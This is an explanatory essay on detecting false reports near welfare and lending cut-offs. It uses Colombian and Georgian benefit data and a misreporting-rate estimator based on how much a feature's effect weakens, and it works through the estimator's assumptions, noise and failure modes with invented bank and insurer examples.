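Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the jump at 47. The questionnaire allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the scores these produce show no jump there. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but a recession would lower scores in general, not move people to exactly 47. The mix of neighbourhoods officials visited stayed fairly constant, so the jump is unlikely to come from officials getting better at finding poor neighbourhoods. The timing and position of the jump therefore make it very likely that somebody was responding to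 the cut-off.

The jump can't show that anyone lied, because a family could also lower its score by really changing. Income counted towards the score, so a family slightly above 47 could turn down some paid work and then answer every question honestly. That would be genuine modification, even though it wasn't the kind of change the government wanted.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from separate household surveys, where people's answers did not affect their benefits. If many families had really become poorer to get under the cut-off, the 2003 survey should also show a jump at 47. Camacho and Conover calculated the score from the survey answers and found no jump. The survey covered only about 18,500 urban households and worded some questions differently, so a small number of real changes might not show up in it, but a response as large as the one in the official records probably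 would.

Other evidence pointed to falsification more directly. Camacho and Conover looked for places and months in which an unusually large share of families matched another family on all four components of the score. They found about 415,000 people this way, 91% of whom officials had recorded after 1997. Of the 415,000, 97% were below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993.

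One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet they all had a score of 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker handled all the interviews. These records look false only when they are compared with each other, because a score of 31 is not odd for one family, and a detector that checks families one at a time would have no basis for flagging any of them.

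Four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula can't produce, all of them below the cut-off. But such cases were rare. When Camacho and Conover recalculated everyone's score from the recorded answers, most matched the official score and the jump at 47 remained. So most of the cheating must have involved the answers rather than the final number.

The jump was also larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, but only in the six months before a vote. This suggests that local politicians were lowering scores to win support, perhaps without the families' knowledge. Some families probably cheated as well, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children.

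They estimate very roughly that three million people had their scores changed. Counting only the people bunched just below 47 would give too low a number, because some of the most obviously false records are far from the cut-off. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 are an example, and the impossible whole-number scores averaged 20. Someone inventing answers has no need to stop at 47, so a smooth distribution around a cut-off doesn't prove that the reports are honest.

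Real and false responses also occur together under wealth taxes, where people may save less or hide what they have. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites research that found both among the very rich. It also describes a French study by Garbinti and colleagues, who found no bunching where only the tax rate rose but a lot where taxpayers had to start providing more information. A higher tax rate gives people a reason to save less and to hide wealth, while a demand for more information mostly matters to people with something to hide, although some may just dislike the paperwork. What changes at a cut-off can therefore give a clue about whether the response is real or false.

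### Missing livestock in Georgia

The country of Georgia also uses a score to decide which families get cash benefits. Under the 2019 rates, a family with a score just below 65,000 received 30 lari a month for each member, and a family just above received only a separate payment for children. Crossing the line therefore cost a family of four 120 lari a month. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied families with children near the cut-offs, whose income averaged only 288 lari a month.

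In Georgia, a family that thought its score was wrong could ask for another interview after a year. First scores were spread smoothly across the 65,000 line, but final scores bunched just below it. About 10% of families just below the line asked for another interview, and about 30% of those just above it did. Interviews started by the agency showed no such jump, so it was clearly the families who were responding.

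To find out how families lowered their scores, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared the first and last interviews of families whose first score was between 65,000 and 70,000. They used families whom the agency had chosen to interview again as a benchmark for ordinary changes. Families who had asked to be interviewed again were more likely to have lost livestock or other rural assets since the first interview. Their land and buildings didn't change in this way.

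According to the paper's abstract, these families mainly hid their assets before the inspection. The main text more cautiously refers to "selling, or misreporting rural assets". A family that sells its cow has made a genuine modification, while one that leaves the cow with a neighbour for the day is misreporting, but the interviewer sees no cow in either case. Land and buildings stayed the same, but this doesn't help much to tell the two apart, because such assets are harder both to hide and to sell quickly.

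McConnell and Millán-Quijano count every request for another interview as an attempt at manipulation, but some could be honest. A family whose first score is too high by mistake has much more reason to complain at 65,500 than at 64,500, where it already gets the money. The number of honest complaints would therefore also jump at the cut-off.

The agency could cancel a family's score if it caught the family cheating. If the extra requests above 65,000 came mainly from cheats, and the agency was good at catching them, it should have cancelled a larger share of those families' scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano found no significant jump in that share. We can't tell from the figures whether many of the extra requests were honest or the agency missed many of the lies.

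They also estimated what share of the families who would otherwise have been just above the line got under it. Two standard bunching methods gave 13.3% and 11.4%, and their own method, which uses the jump in successful requests, gave 11.7%. The close agreement is good evidence about how many families crossed, but all three methods count a family that sold its cow the same as a family that hid one.

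The same is true of the paper's estimate of the cost, about 109,000 lari a month, or a quarter of what the government originally paid to families with first scores between 65,000 and 70,000. The estimate includes payments to any family that had really become poor enough to qualify.

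## How can a later outcome reveal the share of false reports?

A Georgian family that has sold its cow no longer gets its milk, while a family that left its cow with a neighbour for the day still does. Anyone who knew how much milk the families had the following month could therefore estimate how many had really sold their cows. The bank can likewise use repayments on an earlier loan to estimate how many reported jobs are invented. If many are, people who report a job will repay less often than people with jobs usually do.

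In *Disentangling misreporting from genuine adaptation in strategic settings*, Zapzalka and colleagues use this idea to estimate the misreporting rate. They measure a feature's effect on a later outcome twice, once in clean data and once in new data that may contain false reports. The more the effect weakens in the new data, the larger the share of new reports that are false. The comparison works even if many people have really changed, because a real job affects repayment just as much no matter how many people get one.

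### How false reports dilute an effect

Suppose first that a job has the same effect on everyone and that people with and without jobs are otherwise alike. Let p1 be the chance that someone with a job repays the earlier loan, and p0 the chance that someone without a job does. The true effect of a job is p1 − p0. Let m be the misreporting rate.

The people who report a job are a mixture. A share 1 − m really have one and repay with probability p1, and a share m invented it and repay with probability p0. Their overall repayment rate is

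(1 − m) × p1 + m × p0

If nobody with a job hides it, the people who report no job all lack one, so their repayment rate is simply p0. The apparent effect of a job is the difference between the two groups:

apparent effect = (1 − m) × p1 + m × p0 − p0 = (1 − m) × (p1 − p0)

This is the equation that the bank couldn't solve without knowing the true effect. It rearranges to

m = 1 − (apparent effect ÷ true effect)

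Epidemiologists deal with the same kind of mixture when medical records are wrong. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) gives an example from Finland in the winter of 2016/17. The national register listed 51% of people aged 70 to 79 as vaccinated against flu, but a survey put the figure at 64%, so the register was missing about a fifth of vaccinations. Among everyone aged 65 and over, the estimated risk of flu was 16% for people recorded as vaccinated and 20% for the rest, which suggests that the vaccine cut the risk by 20%. But the rest included vaccinated people whose records were missing, so the group's risk was lower than that of people who were actually unvaccinated. Correcting for this raised the estimated reduction in risk to 24%.

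The economist Aigner published the general result in 1973. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, writes it in a form that covers errors in both directions:

apparent effect = true effect × (1 − false share − missed share)

The false share is the proportion of people recorded as having the feature who actually lack it, and the missed share is the proportion of those recorded as lacking it who actually have it. If nobody hides a job, the missed share is zero, the false share is m, and the formula becomes the one above.

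According to *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019), Aigner used outside information about the error rates to recover the true effect, as Baum and colleagues did with the Finnish survey. Zapzalka and colleagues do the reverse, using outside information about the true effect to recover the error rate.

### Solving the employment example

In the year before the bank began rewarding employment, 200 of its 1,000 applicants had a job. Suppose that 160 of them (80%) repaid their earlier loan, as did 320 of the other 800 (40%). Nobody had a reason to lie that year, so the true effect of a job is 0.40. The next year, 400 applicants reported a job and the apparent effect was only 0.32. Therefore

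m = 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.20

One in five of the reported jobs is false, which means 80 of the 400.

| | Year before the rule | Next year, as reported | Next year, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a job | 200 | 400 | 320 |
| Share of all applicants | 20% | 40% | 32% |

The reported employment rate rose by 20 percentage points, of which 12 are real and 8 are false.

The 12 real points include everything that changed the true employment rate. Some applicants may have found work because the bank rewarded it, but the economy may also have improved, or more people with jobs may have applied. The calculation can't separate these causes or show which 80 applicants invented their jobs.

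The bank can work out two more figures from m, as Zapzalka and colleagues show. Multiplying m by the reported employment rate gives 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, so 8% of all applicants made a false report. Of the 680 applicants who really had no job and so could gain from lying, 80, or about 12%, did lie. For deciding how far to trust a reported job, the relevant figure is still m, or 20%.

### When a job helps some people more than others

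A job may matter more to some applicants than to others. Suppose graduates often have savings, so a job raises their chance of repaying by only 0.20, while for everyone else it raises the chance by 0.60. Keep the same totals as before, with 320 real jobs and 80 invented ones:

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Really have a job | 240 | 80 |
| Invented a job | 20 | 60 |
| Report a job | 260 | 140 |
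| Report no job | 150 | 450 |
| True effect of a job | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Among graduates, 240 of the 260 reported jobs are real, so the apparent effect is 0.20 × 240/260, or about 0.185. Among the others, 80 of the 140 reported jobs are real, so it is 0.60 × 80/140, or about 0.343. Averaged over all 400 people who report a job, the apparent effect is 0.24 and the true effect is 0.34. The simple formula would give a share of false reports of 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.34, or about 29%, although the correct share is still 20%.

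The simple formula goes wrong because most of the people who lied are not graduates, and a job would have made a bigger difference to them than to the typical person who reports having one. Each invented job therefore lowers the average effect by more than the formula assumes.

The general formula corrects this by using a different average in the denominator:

m = (τ′ − τ) ÷ δ′

- τ′ (tau prime) is the effect found in the clean data, averaged over the people in the new data who report a job. Here it is 0.34.
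- τ (tau) is the apparent effect found in the new data, averaged over the same people. Here it is 0.24.
- δ′ (delta prime) is the effect found in the clean data, averaged over the people in the new data who report no job. Here it is (150 × 0.20 + 450 × 0.60) ÷ 600 = 0.50.

This gives (0.34 − 0.24) ÷ 0.50 = 0.20, as it should.

Counting people shows the reason for each average. If all 400 reported jobs had been real, they would have produced 400 × 0.34 = 136 extra repayments. There were only 400 × 0.24 = 96, so 40 are missing. A real job would have raised the chance of repayment by an average of 0.50 among the people who lied, so 40 missing repayments mean that 40 / 0.50 = 80 people lied.

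τ′ and τ have to cover the same people. If the bank instead averaged the clean effect over the people who had jobs in the clean year, and half of them were graduates, it would get 0.40 instead of 0.34. Part of the drop to 0.24 would then come from the larger share of graduates among those reporting a job the next year rather than from lying.

The denominator should be an average over the people who lied, but the bank doesn't know who they are. It can average over the people who report no job instead, if those who lied are a random selection of everyone without a job. In the table, graduates make up a quarter of both the people who lied and those who honestly report no job. If a job has the same effect on everyone, τ′ and δ′ are equal and the general formula reduces to the simple one.

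### What the method assumes

The formula relies on people lying only in the direction that the rule rewards. If a bank rewards employment, for example, an applicant without a job may claim to have one, but nobody with a job claims to be unemployed. This is plausible, and it means that everyone who reports having no job really has none.

False reports must also depend only on the true feature. Among applicants without a job, those who lie should be no younger or better educated than those who don't, and no more likely to repay. If they differ in education, the people who report no job are a poor stand-in for them in the denominator. If they differ in their chance of repaying, even after allowing for education and other characteristics, the method can no longer treat the outcome as a mixture of two known rates. Farahat shows that Aigner's formula fails in this way for job adverts that a language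 model labelled as remote or not, because the model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. According to the abstract of *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be*, even errors that are approximately unrelated to the outcome may strengthen an apparent effect instead of weakening it.

The bank could relax part of this assumption by calculating a separate rate for each group. In the example, the simple formula gives about 8% for graduates and 43% for the others, and the average of these rates, weighted by the number of reported jobs, is again 20%. This works even if graduates are more or less inclined to lie than others. But it requires a job to have a clear effect within every group, and if the bank grouped people by many characteristics, some groups would contain only a few people.

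A third assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. For example, being well organised might help people both find work and repay loans, and banks rarely measure it. Zapzalka and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm this assumption.

However, the bank doesn't need to measure everything that makes agents differ. Zapzalka and colleagues give examples from health insurance, where the agents are insurers and the feature is a diagnosis. If sicker people tend to choose private insurance, the analyst doesn't need to know why, because this changes how many patients have the illness but not how the illness affects them. People who prefer private insurance may also have worse health outcomes for other reasons, but this doesn't matter because the analyst compares patients of the same insurer with each other. And if an insurer improves its customers' health with free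 gym memberships, the analyst doesn't need to know about the memberships.

*Overlap* means that every kind of person in the comparison appears both with and without the feature. If none of the 19-year-olds in the clean data had a job, the bank can't use that data to learn how having a job affects the outcome for 19-year-olds. It would have to leave 19-year-olds out or guess from older applicants.

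*Consistency* means that the outcome the bank observes for someone with a job is the outcome that person would have if an intervention gave them a job. This requires "having a job" to mean something definite. If it covers both a permanent post and one shift a month, there is no single effect to estimate.

The last assumption is that, for people with the same measured characteristics, a job has the same average effect on repayment in the new data as in the clean data. The repayment rates themselves may change. Suppose a recession lowers everyone's chance of repaying by 10 points, to 70% with a job and 30% without. If 20% of reported jobs are false, people who report a job repay 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. The apparent effect is still 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32, so the estimated share of false reports is still 20%.

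This assumption is easier to believe than the one behind comparing reported rates, which is that the *number* of people with jobs stayed the same. A rule that rewards employment obviously gives people a reason to find work, but it less obviously changes how much a job helps them repay. It still could, for instance if applicants take very short jobs just to satisfy the bank.

### Estimating the three averages

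With only two groups of applicants, the bank could do all this by hand. Real records contain many characteristics in many combinations, so Zapzalka and colleagues use machine learning to predict outcomes. For a single agent, the steps are:

1. Train a model on the clean data to predict repayment from a person's characteristics and true employment status.
2. Train a second model on most of the agent's new data to predict repayment from the same characteristics and *reported* employment status.
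3. Take the people in the rest of the new data who report a job. For each of them, run both models twice, once with employment set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and note the difference between the two predictions.
4. Average the first model's differences to get τ′ and the second model's differences to get τ.
5. Take the people in the rest of the new data who report no job, and average the first model's differences over them to get δ′.
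6. Calculate (τ′ − τ) ÷ δ′.

If there are several agents, such as competing insurers, the analyst repeats every step except step 1 for each of them. Zapzalka and colleagues train on 80% of the new data and calculate the averages from the other 20%. Flexible models can pick up accidental patterns in the records they train on, so applying them to other records is safer. The analyst doesn't need to split the clean data, which is used only to train the first model.

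Both models use XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees into a prediction. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) describes it as a reliable default for data in tables. Employment is one input among many, an arrangement called an *S-learner* (S for "single", because one model covers people with and without the feature).

An S-learner can miss the effect it is supposed to measure. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) explains that some algorithms may never use the feature of interest, because they treat it like any other input. False reports make reported employment a weaker predictor of repayment, so the second model is more likely than the first to leave it out. If it does, the apparent effect will be too small and the estimated misreporting rate too high. A *T-learner* avoids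 this by training separate models for people with and without the feature, but neither model can learn from the other group's records, which is a disadvantage if the effect is simple.

### Why a weak effect gives a noisy answer

Even if every assumption holds, the bank has a limited number of applicants, and some of the difference between 0.40 and 0.32 could be luck. Zapzalka and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate for large samples, treating the two datasets as equal in size. Their formula has several terms, but it simplifies to

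standard error of m ≈ SD(τ′ − τ − m × δ′) ÷ |δ′|

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance alone. SD measures how much the quantity in brackets would vary from one sample to another. This is divided by δ′, the effect of a job on repayment, so if that effect is only a quarter as large, the same chance variation in the data makes the standard error four times as large. The bank would then need about sixteen times as many applicants to get the same precision, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

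For the bank, the numbers are sobering. Suppose again that a job has the same effect on everyone, that 40% of people without a job repay, and that the true misreporting rate is 20%. About 95% of estimates would then fall in these ranges:

| Applicants in each year | True effect 0.40 | True effect 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% to 40% | Wider than 0% to 100% |
| 100,000 | 18% to 22% | 11% to 29% |

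With 1,000 applicants a year, then, the 20% estimate is consistent with nobody lying. A small lender could use the method to rule out very widespread lying, but not to get a precise rate. The method suits agents with many records, such as national insurers.

The formula can produce estimates below 0% or above 100%. For an agent that never lies, chance alone will make the estimate negative about half the time. An estimate such as −2% therefore doesn't indicate a problem, as long as its margin of error includes zero.

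A decision-maker who can choose among several later outcomes should prefer one that the feature strongly affects. For employment, keeping up with loan payments is probably better than moving house. But the outcome that the feature affects most may also depend on the report through the bank's decision, as repayment of the *new* loan does.

### The loan-fraud simulation

Checking an estimated misreporting rate requires knowing the true rate, so Zapzalka and colleagues tested the estimator on their simulated loan data, in which they chose how many people would lie. They took the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real people from *Default of Credit Card Clients*, a public dataset about credit card customers in Taiwan, and generated the rest of the data.

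They first decided at random who would be strategic. The probability ranged from 10% to 70% depending on sex and marital status. The strategic applicants made up the new data and everyone else made up the clean data, so the two datasets contained different mixes of people, as they probably would in practice. Each person then had a chance of really having a job, and a chance of the later outcome:

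chance of a job = 0.05 + 0.05 × education + 0.3 × sex × marriage + 0.1 × age² + 0.3 × strategic

chance of the outcome = 0.05 + 0.05 × education + 0.3 × sex × marriage + 0.1 × age² + 0.4 × job

Education, sex, marriage, strategic and job are each 0 or 1, and age runs from 0 for the youngest person to 1 for the oldest. The first four terms are the same in both lines, which builds in confounding. Someone with a 1 for both sex and marriage is 30 percentage points more likely to have a job and, separately, 30 percentage points more likely to have the outcome.

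The researchers varied one setting at a time. They tried seven levels of real change, in which being strategic raised the chance of a job by 0 to 30 points. They also tried five sizes for the effect of a job on the outcome, from 10 to 50 points, and five misreporting rates, from 0% to 20%. They ran each experiment 100 times, redrawing all the generated values each time, and compared their estimator with three others.

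The *unadjusted version* also compares effects in the clean and new data, but it ignores age, sex, education and marital status, so a real change can look like false reporting. Suppose half of the people in each dataset have a 35% chance of having a job in the clean data and, without a job, a 35% chance of the outcome. For the other half, both chances are 5%. A job raises everyone's chance of the outcome by 40 percentage points. In the clean data, most people with jobs come from the first half, who do better anyway, so the raw effect (the difference in outcome rates between people with and without jobs) is 54 points. Now suppose everyone's chance of having a job really is 30 points higher in the new data. The people with jobs are then a more even mix of the two halves, and the raw effect falls to 49 points. The unadjusted version would put the share of false job reports at about 9%, even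 though every report is true. Within each half, the effect is 40 points in both datasets, so an estimator that compares like with like gives 0%.

The *direct-effect estimate* compares how often similar people report a job in the two datasets and treats the whole difference as lying. It refines the comparison that would have given the bank 50% instead of 20%. Its name comes from mediation analysis, which tries to separate a cause's direct effect from the effect that passes through something else. Here, the direct effect is the effect of being strategic on the report, apart from any effect that passes through real employment, and it can't be isolated without knowing who is really employed.

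The *outlier detector* learns which characteristics and outcomes are normal for people with jobs in the clean data, then counts how many people who report a job in the new data look abnormal. The researchers used a standard program called a one-class support vector machine and set it to treat very few honest records as abnormal.

| Estimator | As real change increases | As the effect of a job increases | As misreporting increases |
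|---|---|---|---|
| Zapzalka and colleagues' estimator | Stays accurate | Stays accurate and gets less noisy | Stays accurate |
| Unadjusted version | Gets worse | Gets better, but still biased | Biased |
| Direct-effect estimate | Accurate only with no real change | Biased by the same amount | Biased |
| Outlier detector | Biased | Biased by the same amount | Gives about the same answer throughout |

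The results match the theory closely. The new estimator was right on average in every setting, and its estimates varied most when a job had the smallest effect on the outcome. The unadjusted version improved as that effect grew, because the distortion from confounding shrank relative to it. The outlier detector failed because the invented jobs again looked ordinary.

These results are only limited evidence for the method, because the simulated data satisfy all of its assumptions. The simulation picks at random which jobless strategic applicants lie, there are no hidden confounders, and a job has the same effect in both datasets. The experiment confirms that the algebra is right and that the estimator can handle a realistic amount of noise, which was worth checking given the weaknesses of S-learners. It doesn't show how often real data meet the assumptions. It also tested no misreporting rate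 above 20%, although the formula has no such limit.

Four further simulations changed the causal graph. In some, strategic applicants could really improve their education, which then helped them to find work, and in two of these a job also had a larger effect on educated people. The estimator remained accurate, even when the researchers deliberately left marital status out of the calculation in settings where it affected who was strategic and who had a job, but not the outcome. Without marital status, however, the direct-effect estimate was wrong even when being strategic had no direct effect on real employment.

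## What happens to the estimate when its assumptions fail?

Real agents and real records may break the assumptions behind the estimator of Zapzalka and colleagues. The calculations below extend the bank example with invented numbers to show how large the errors would be. They don't come from a published study.

The bank's estimate was 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 20%, where 0.40 is the effect of a job on repayment in the clean data and 0.32 is the apparent effect in the new data. This is correct only if false reports caused the whole drop. The estimate is too high if something else also lowered the apparent effect, and too low if something raised it.

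### Real changes that look like lies

Suppose an illness raises a patient's chance of dying within a year from 5% to 45%, an effect of 0.40. An insurer reports only true diagnoses, but its better care lowers the 45% to 37%. The effect is now 0.32, so the method estimates a misreporting rate of 20% when the true rate is zero.

Another insurer gives ordinary care and invents 20% of its diagnoses. Among the patients it reports as ill, 37% die (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5%), the same share as at the first insurer. No amount of data on diagnoses and deaths is enough to tell the two apart, so the first insurer could be accused of fraud because it gives better care.

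If an insurer both lies and changes the effect of the illness, then

estimated rate = 1 − (1 − true rate) × (effect now ÷ effect in the clean data)

When 20% of diagnoses are false, good care raises the estimate to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If care is bad enough to raise the effect to 0.50, the estimate falls to zero.

Finding more illness causes a similar problem. Suppose an insurer honestly reports 400 cases. Doctors would have noticed 200 of them anyway, and these have the usual effect of 0.40. The insurer found the other 200 by screening, and they are milder, with an effect of 0.24. The average effect is 0.32, so the estimate is again 20%. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) treats such differences as hidden versions of a treatment and develops ways to bound the bias they cause. An analyst can also compare cases of similar severity, but insurance records may not show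 severity, and an insurer that invents illnesses can also exaggerate how severe they are.

In the extreme case, a real change has no effect on the outcome. Suppose all 400 reported jobs are real, but 80 last only three weeks and don't help anyone repay. Then 288 of the 400 repay, the same number as when 80 people invented their jobs. The assumption that Zapzalka and colleagues call "useful modifications" doesn't rule out these useless jobs, because it only requires agents to change the feature itself or something that causes it. The separate assumption that a job's average effect stays the same does rule them out.

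A different downstream outcome can separate useless jobs from invented ones. Even a three-week job pays wages, so the bank could check whether the applicant's account received any that month. Suppose that in the clean data, 95% of people with a job received wages, as did 5% of people without one, who might have been owed money from an old job. The effect of having a job on receiving wages is then 0.90.

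| | Apparent effect on wages | Estimate from wages | Apparent effect on repayment | Estimate from repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 jobs are invented | 0.72 | 20% | 0.32 | 20% |
| 80 jobs are real but useless | 0.90 | 0% | 0.32 | 20% |

Random false reports shrink a feature's measured effect on every outcome by the same proportion, so if different outcomes give different estimates of misreporting, this suggests that something else has changed. The best outcome for detecting lies is one that any real change in the feature would affect, even a pointless change. For example, parents who fill an attic with unread books have spent money on them, even if their child does no better at school, so spending on books is a better test of whether they lied than school results.

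Outcomes this close to the feature can be easy to fake. A friend can send a transfer labelled "wages", and an insurer can order a test to support an invented diagnosis. Agreement between outcomes doesn't prove lying, because good care might reduce deaths and hospital stays by the same proportion.

### When the report or the agent changes the outcome

Suppose reporting a job gets an applicant a new loan, and she puts some of the money toward the old one. This raises her chance of repaying the old loan by 4 percentage points, whether or not the job is real. With 80 invented jobs, 76% of the people who report a job now repay, instead of 72%. The apparent effect is 0.36, so the estimate is 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.40 = 10%, half the true rate. If the increase were 8 points, the estimate would be 0% and would miss all the invented jobs.

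The error equals the boost divided by the true effect, here 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 10 percentage points. If a job raised repayment by only 0.10, the same boost would lower the estimate by 40 percentage points. Weaker effects therefore increase both this bias and the noise.

With illness and death, the estimate of misreporting can instead be too high. Even a false diagnosis may bring a visit from a nurse, who notices some other problem. If this lowers the chance of dying by 4 percentage points, a true misreporting rate of 20% looks like 30%.

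Using only payments due before the bank acts on the report avoids this problem, but a new job may have had little time to affect those payments, which makes the estimate noisier.

Agents may also change the outcome deliberately. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects in Strategic Equilibrium Systems* (2025) lists attempts to influence causal estimates among the difficulties of studying strategic agents. Suppose a broker submitted all 400 applications that report a job. At the 80% repayment rate in the clean data, 320 of these clients would repay, but only 288 do. If the broker secretly pays the last instalment for 32 of the others, the estimate falls to zero. The broker profits if the commission on the false applications exceeds the cost of the instalments.

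The bank could choose an outcome that the broker can't easily influence, or keep its choice secret. When insurers are scored, death is a useful measure because they can't easily fake it. Secrecy may last only until the bank has to justify a penalty.

Honest mistakes in recording the outcome can also change the estimate. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, note that errors unrelated to anything else normally shrink an effect. If the bank's records miss one repayment in ten in both years, both effects shrink by 10% and the estimate stays at 20%. If they miss one in ten only in the new data, the apparent effect there is 0.288 and the estimate rises to 28%.

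The errors may also differ between groups, for example if an insurer tracks patients with a diagnosis more closely and so records more of their falls. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, suggest checking for this with an outcome that the treatment can't plausibly affect. The check works only if the same unmeasured factors determine whether each outcome gets recorded.

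### False reports that aren't random

The proof by Zapzalka and colleagues requires agents to choose at random whom to lie about among the people who lack the feature. A sensible cheat would choose selectively. For example, an insurer that wants to invent a heart condition would do better to pick a frail patient than a fit one.

In the bank's case, 680 applicants have no job, and 272 of them (40%) repay. The estimate depends heavily on how often the 80 who lied repay:

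| Repayment among those who lied | Repayment among all who report a job | Repayment among all who report no job | Estimated misreporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 37.3% | 3% |
| 40% | 72% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 68% | 42.7% | 37% |

If the people who lied about having a job have savings and repay their loans fairly often, their claims look true and the estimate of misreporting is too low. If they are desperate for money and repay less often than other people without jobs, the estimate is much too high. An insurer can hide much of its lying by giving false diagnoses of a deadly illness to frail patients, because they die more often than others.

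*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) finds similar problems in studies that compare changes over time between two groups. If the treatment has a different effect on people placed in the wrong group, the estimated effect can shrink, grow or change sign. The bank's formula would give a negative misreporting rate if the effect grew, and a rate above 100% if it changed sign.

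The bank could measure savings and compare applicants with similar amounts. It could also model who lies, as *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) does for errors in one direction. Modelling this requires something that affects lying but has no other connection with the outcome. If some branches ask for payslips and others don't, the bank could use that difference, but only if customers of the two kinds of branch were otherwise equally likely to repay.

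Without such information, the bank can calculate bounds. Suppose it is confident that people with real jobs still repay 80% of the time, and that those who lied repay between 20% and 60% of the time. Since 72% of all people who report a job repay, the misreporting rate must be between 13% and 40%. The bank can therefore still conclude that some people lied.

### Clean data that miss true cases

When a bank ignores employment, applicants have no reason to lie about it, but they also have little reason to fill in the box. Suppose 80 of the 200 people with jobs in the clean data left it blank, and the bank counted them as having no job. The group without jobs would appear to contain 880 people, of whom 384 (43.6%) repay. The clean effect would appear to be 0.364 instead of 0.40, lowering the estimate from 20% to 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.364 = 12%. If nobody lied in the new data, the estimate would be −10%.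 An estimate clearly below zero is therefore a sign that the clean data may be incomplete.

The error is much smaller for rare features, because it depends on the share of true cases among people whose records don't show the feature. Here that share is 80 out of 880, or 9%. If 2% of people have an illness and the clean data show only half of these cases, the missed cases make up 1% of the people who appear healthy. A true misreporting rate of 20% would then be estimated as 19%.

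That calculation assumes the clean data miss cases at random. They probably miss mild cases most often, so the clean effect is mainly the effect of severe illness. An insurer that honestly records every case then has milder cases on average and appears to be misreporting. Incomplete clean data can therefore push the estimate in either direction. An outside survey, like the one that revealed gaps in Finland's vaccination register, can show how many cases are missing, but it may not show how severe they are.

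### Hidden confounders

Suppose the hidden confounder is how well organised people are. In the clean data, the difference in repayment between people with and without jobs is 0.50, of which 0.40 is the effect of having a job and 0.10 is due to organisation. If the same is true in the new data but 20% of reported jobs are false, the apparent effect is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40. The estimated share of false reports is then 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 20%, which is correct. In this simple case, the hidden confounder doesn't bias the estimate because it inflates both effects by the same proportion.

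But a rule that rewards jobs may change who has one. If less organised people find work too, the 0.10 could disappear, and the difference would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 even if nobody lied. The estimate would again be 20%. In principle, the method can handle any number of real changes, but they make it less likely that a hidden confounder stays the same.

Some unmeasured reasons for choosing an insurer may also affect illness, and others may also affect the chance of dying. Zapzalka and colleagues prove that the analyst can ignore either kind when the other is absent. If both are present, comparing patients of the same insurer can create a link between illness and other causes of death. Suppose people join a private insurer if they are price-sensitive, frail or both. Members who aren't price-sensitive must be frail. If price-sensitive people are less likely to have the illness, members with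 the illness will be frail more often than other members, even if illness and frailty are unrelated in the whole population.

For example, suppose half of all people are price-sensitive and, independently, half are frail. The illness affects 10% of price-sensitive people and 20% of others, and frailty adds 20 percentage points to the chance of dying. Among the insurer's members, 75% of those with the illness are frail, compared with 65% of those without it. This difference adds about 2 points to the illness's apparent effect on the chance of dying. If the true effect is 40 points and the true misreporting rate is 20%, the estimated rate is 16%.

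Random assignment can deal with hidden confounders, but it needs a different formula. Suppose the bank offers job training to randomly chosen applicants, and the training affects repayment only by helping people find work. The bank can then estimate the effect of having a job on repayment by dividing the training's effect on repayment by its effect on reported jobs. Jiang and Ding show that errors in the reported feature make its effect look larger, because they shrink the divisor. If 80 of 680 people without jobs lie, whether or not they were offered training, the apparent effect rises from 0.40 to about 0.45. The bank's usual formula would give −13%.

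### Placebo features

The bank can test its method on a feature that affects repayment but earns applicants no reward, such as whether the applicant lives with a partner. Nobody has a reason to lie about this, so the estimated misreporting rate should be close to zero. If it is 15%, something other than lying has probably weakened the effect, and the 20% estimate for jobs is suspect too. Zapzalka and colleagues check their Medicare estimates this way, using diagnoses that don't increase insurers' payments.

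Such a feature is a kind of *negative control*, a test where the analyst knows that the right answer is zero. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that a negative control can detect a bias only if it shares the causes of that bias with the relationship being studied. Nobody can fully verify that it does, but researchers can give their reasons for believing so. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% gave such reasons.

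The condition is especially hard to meet here because the reward that tempts agents to lie also causes real changes. An insurer has little reason to screen for a diagnosis that pays nothing, so screening may add mild cases only to the diagnoses that pay. Reporting a partner doesn't win anyone a loan, so it can't affect repayment the way reporting a job might. In both cases, the placebo estimate would be zero even though the estimate for the rewarded feature was wrong. Placebos are better at revealing problems that affect both features, such as a shared confounder or a general improvement in care.

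A placebo estimate near zero may also come from two biases that cancel out, or from too little data. A placebo estimate of 2% with a margin of error of 20 points can't rule out a bias as large as the 20% estimate for jobs. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what will count as zero.

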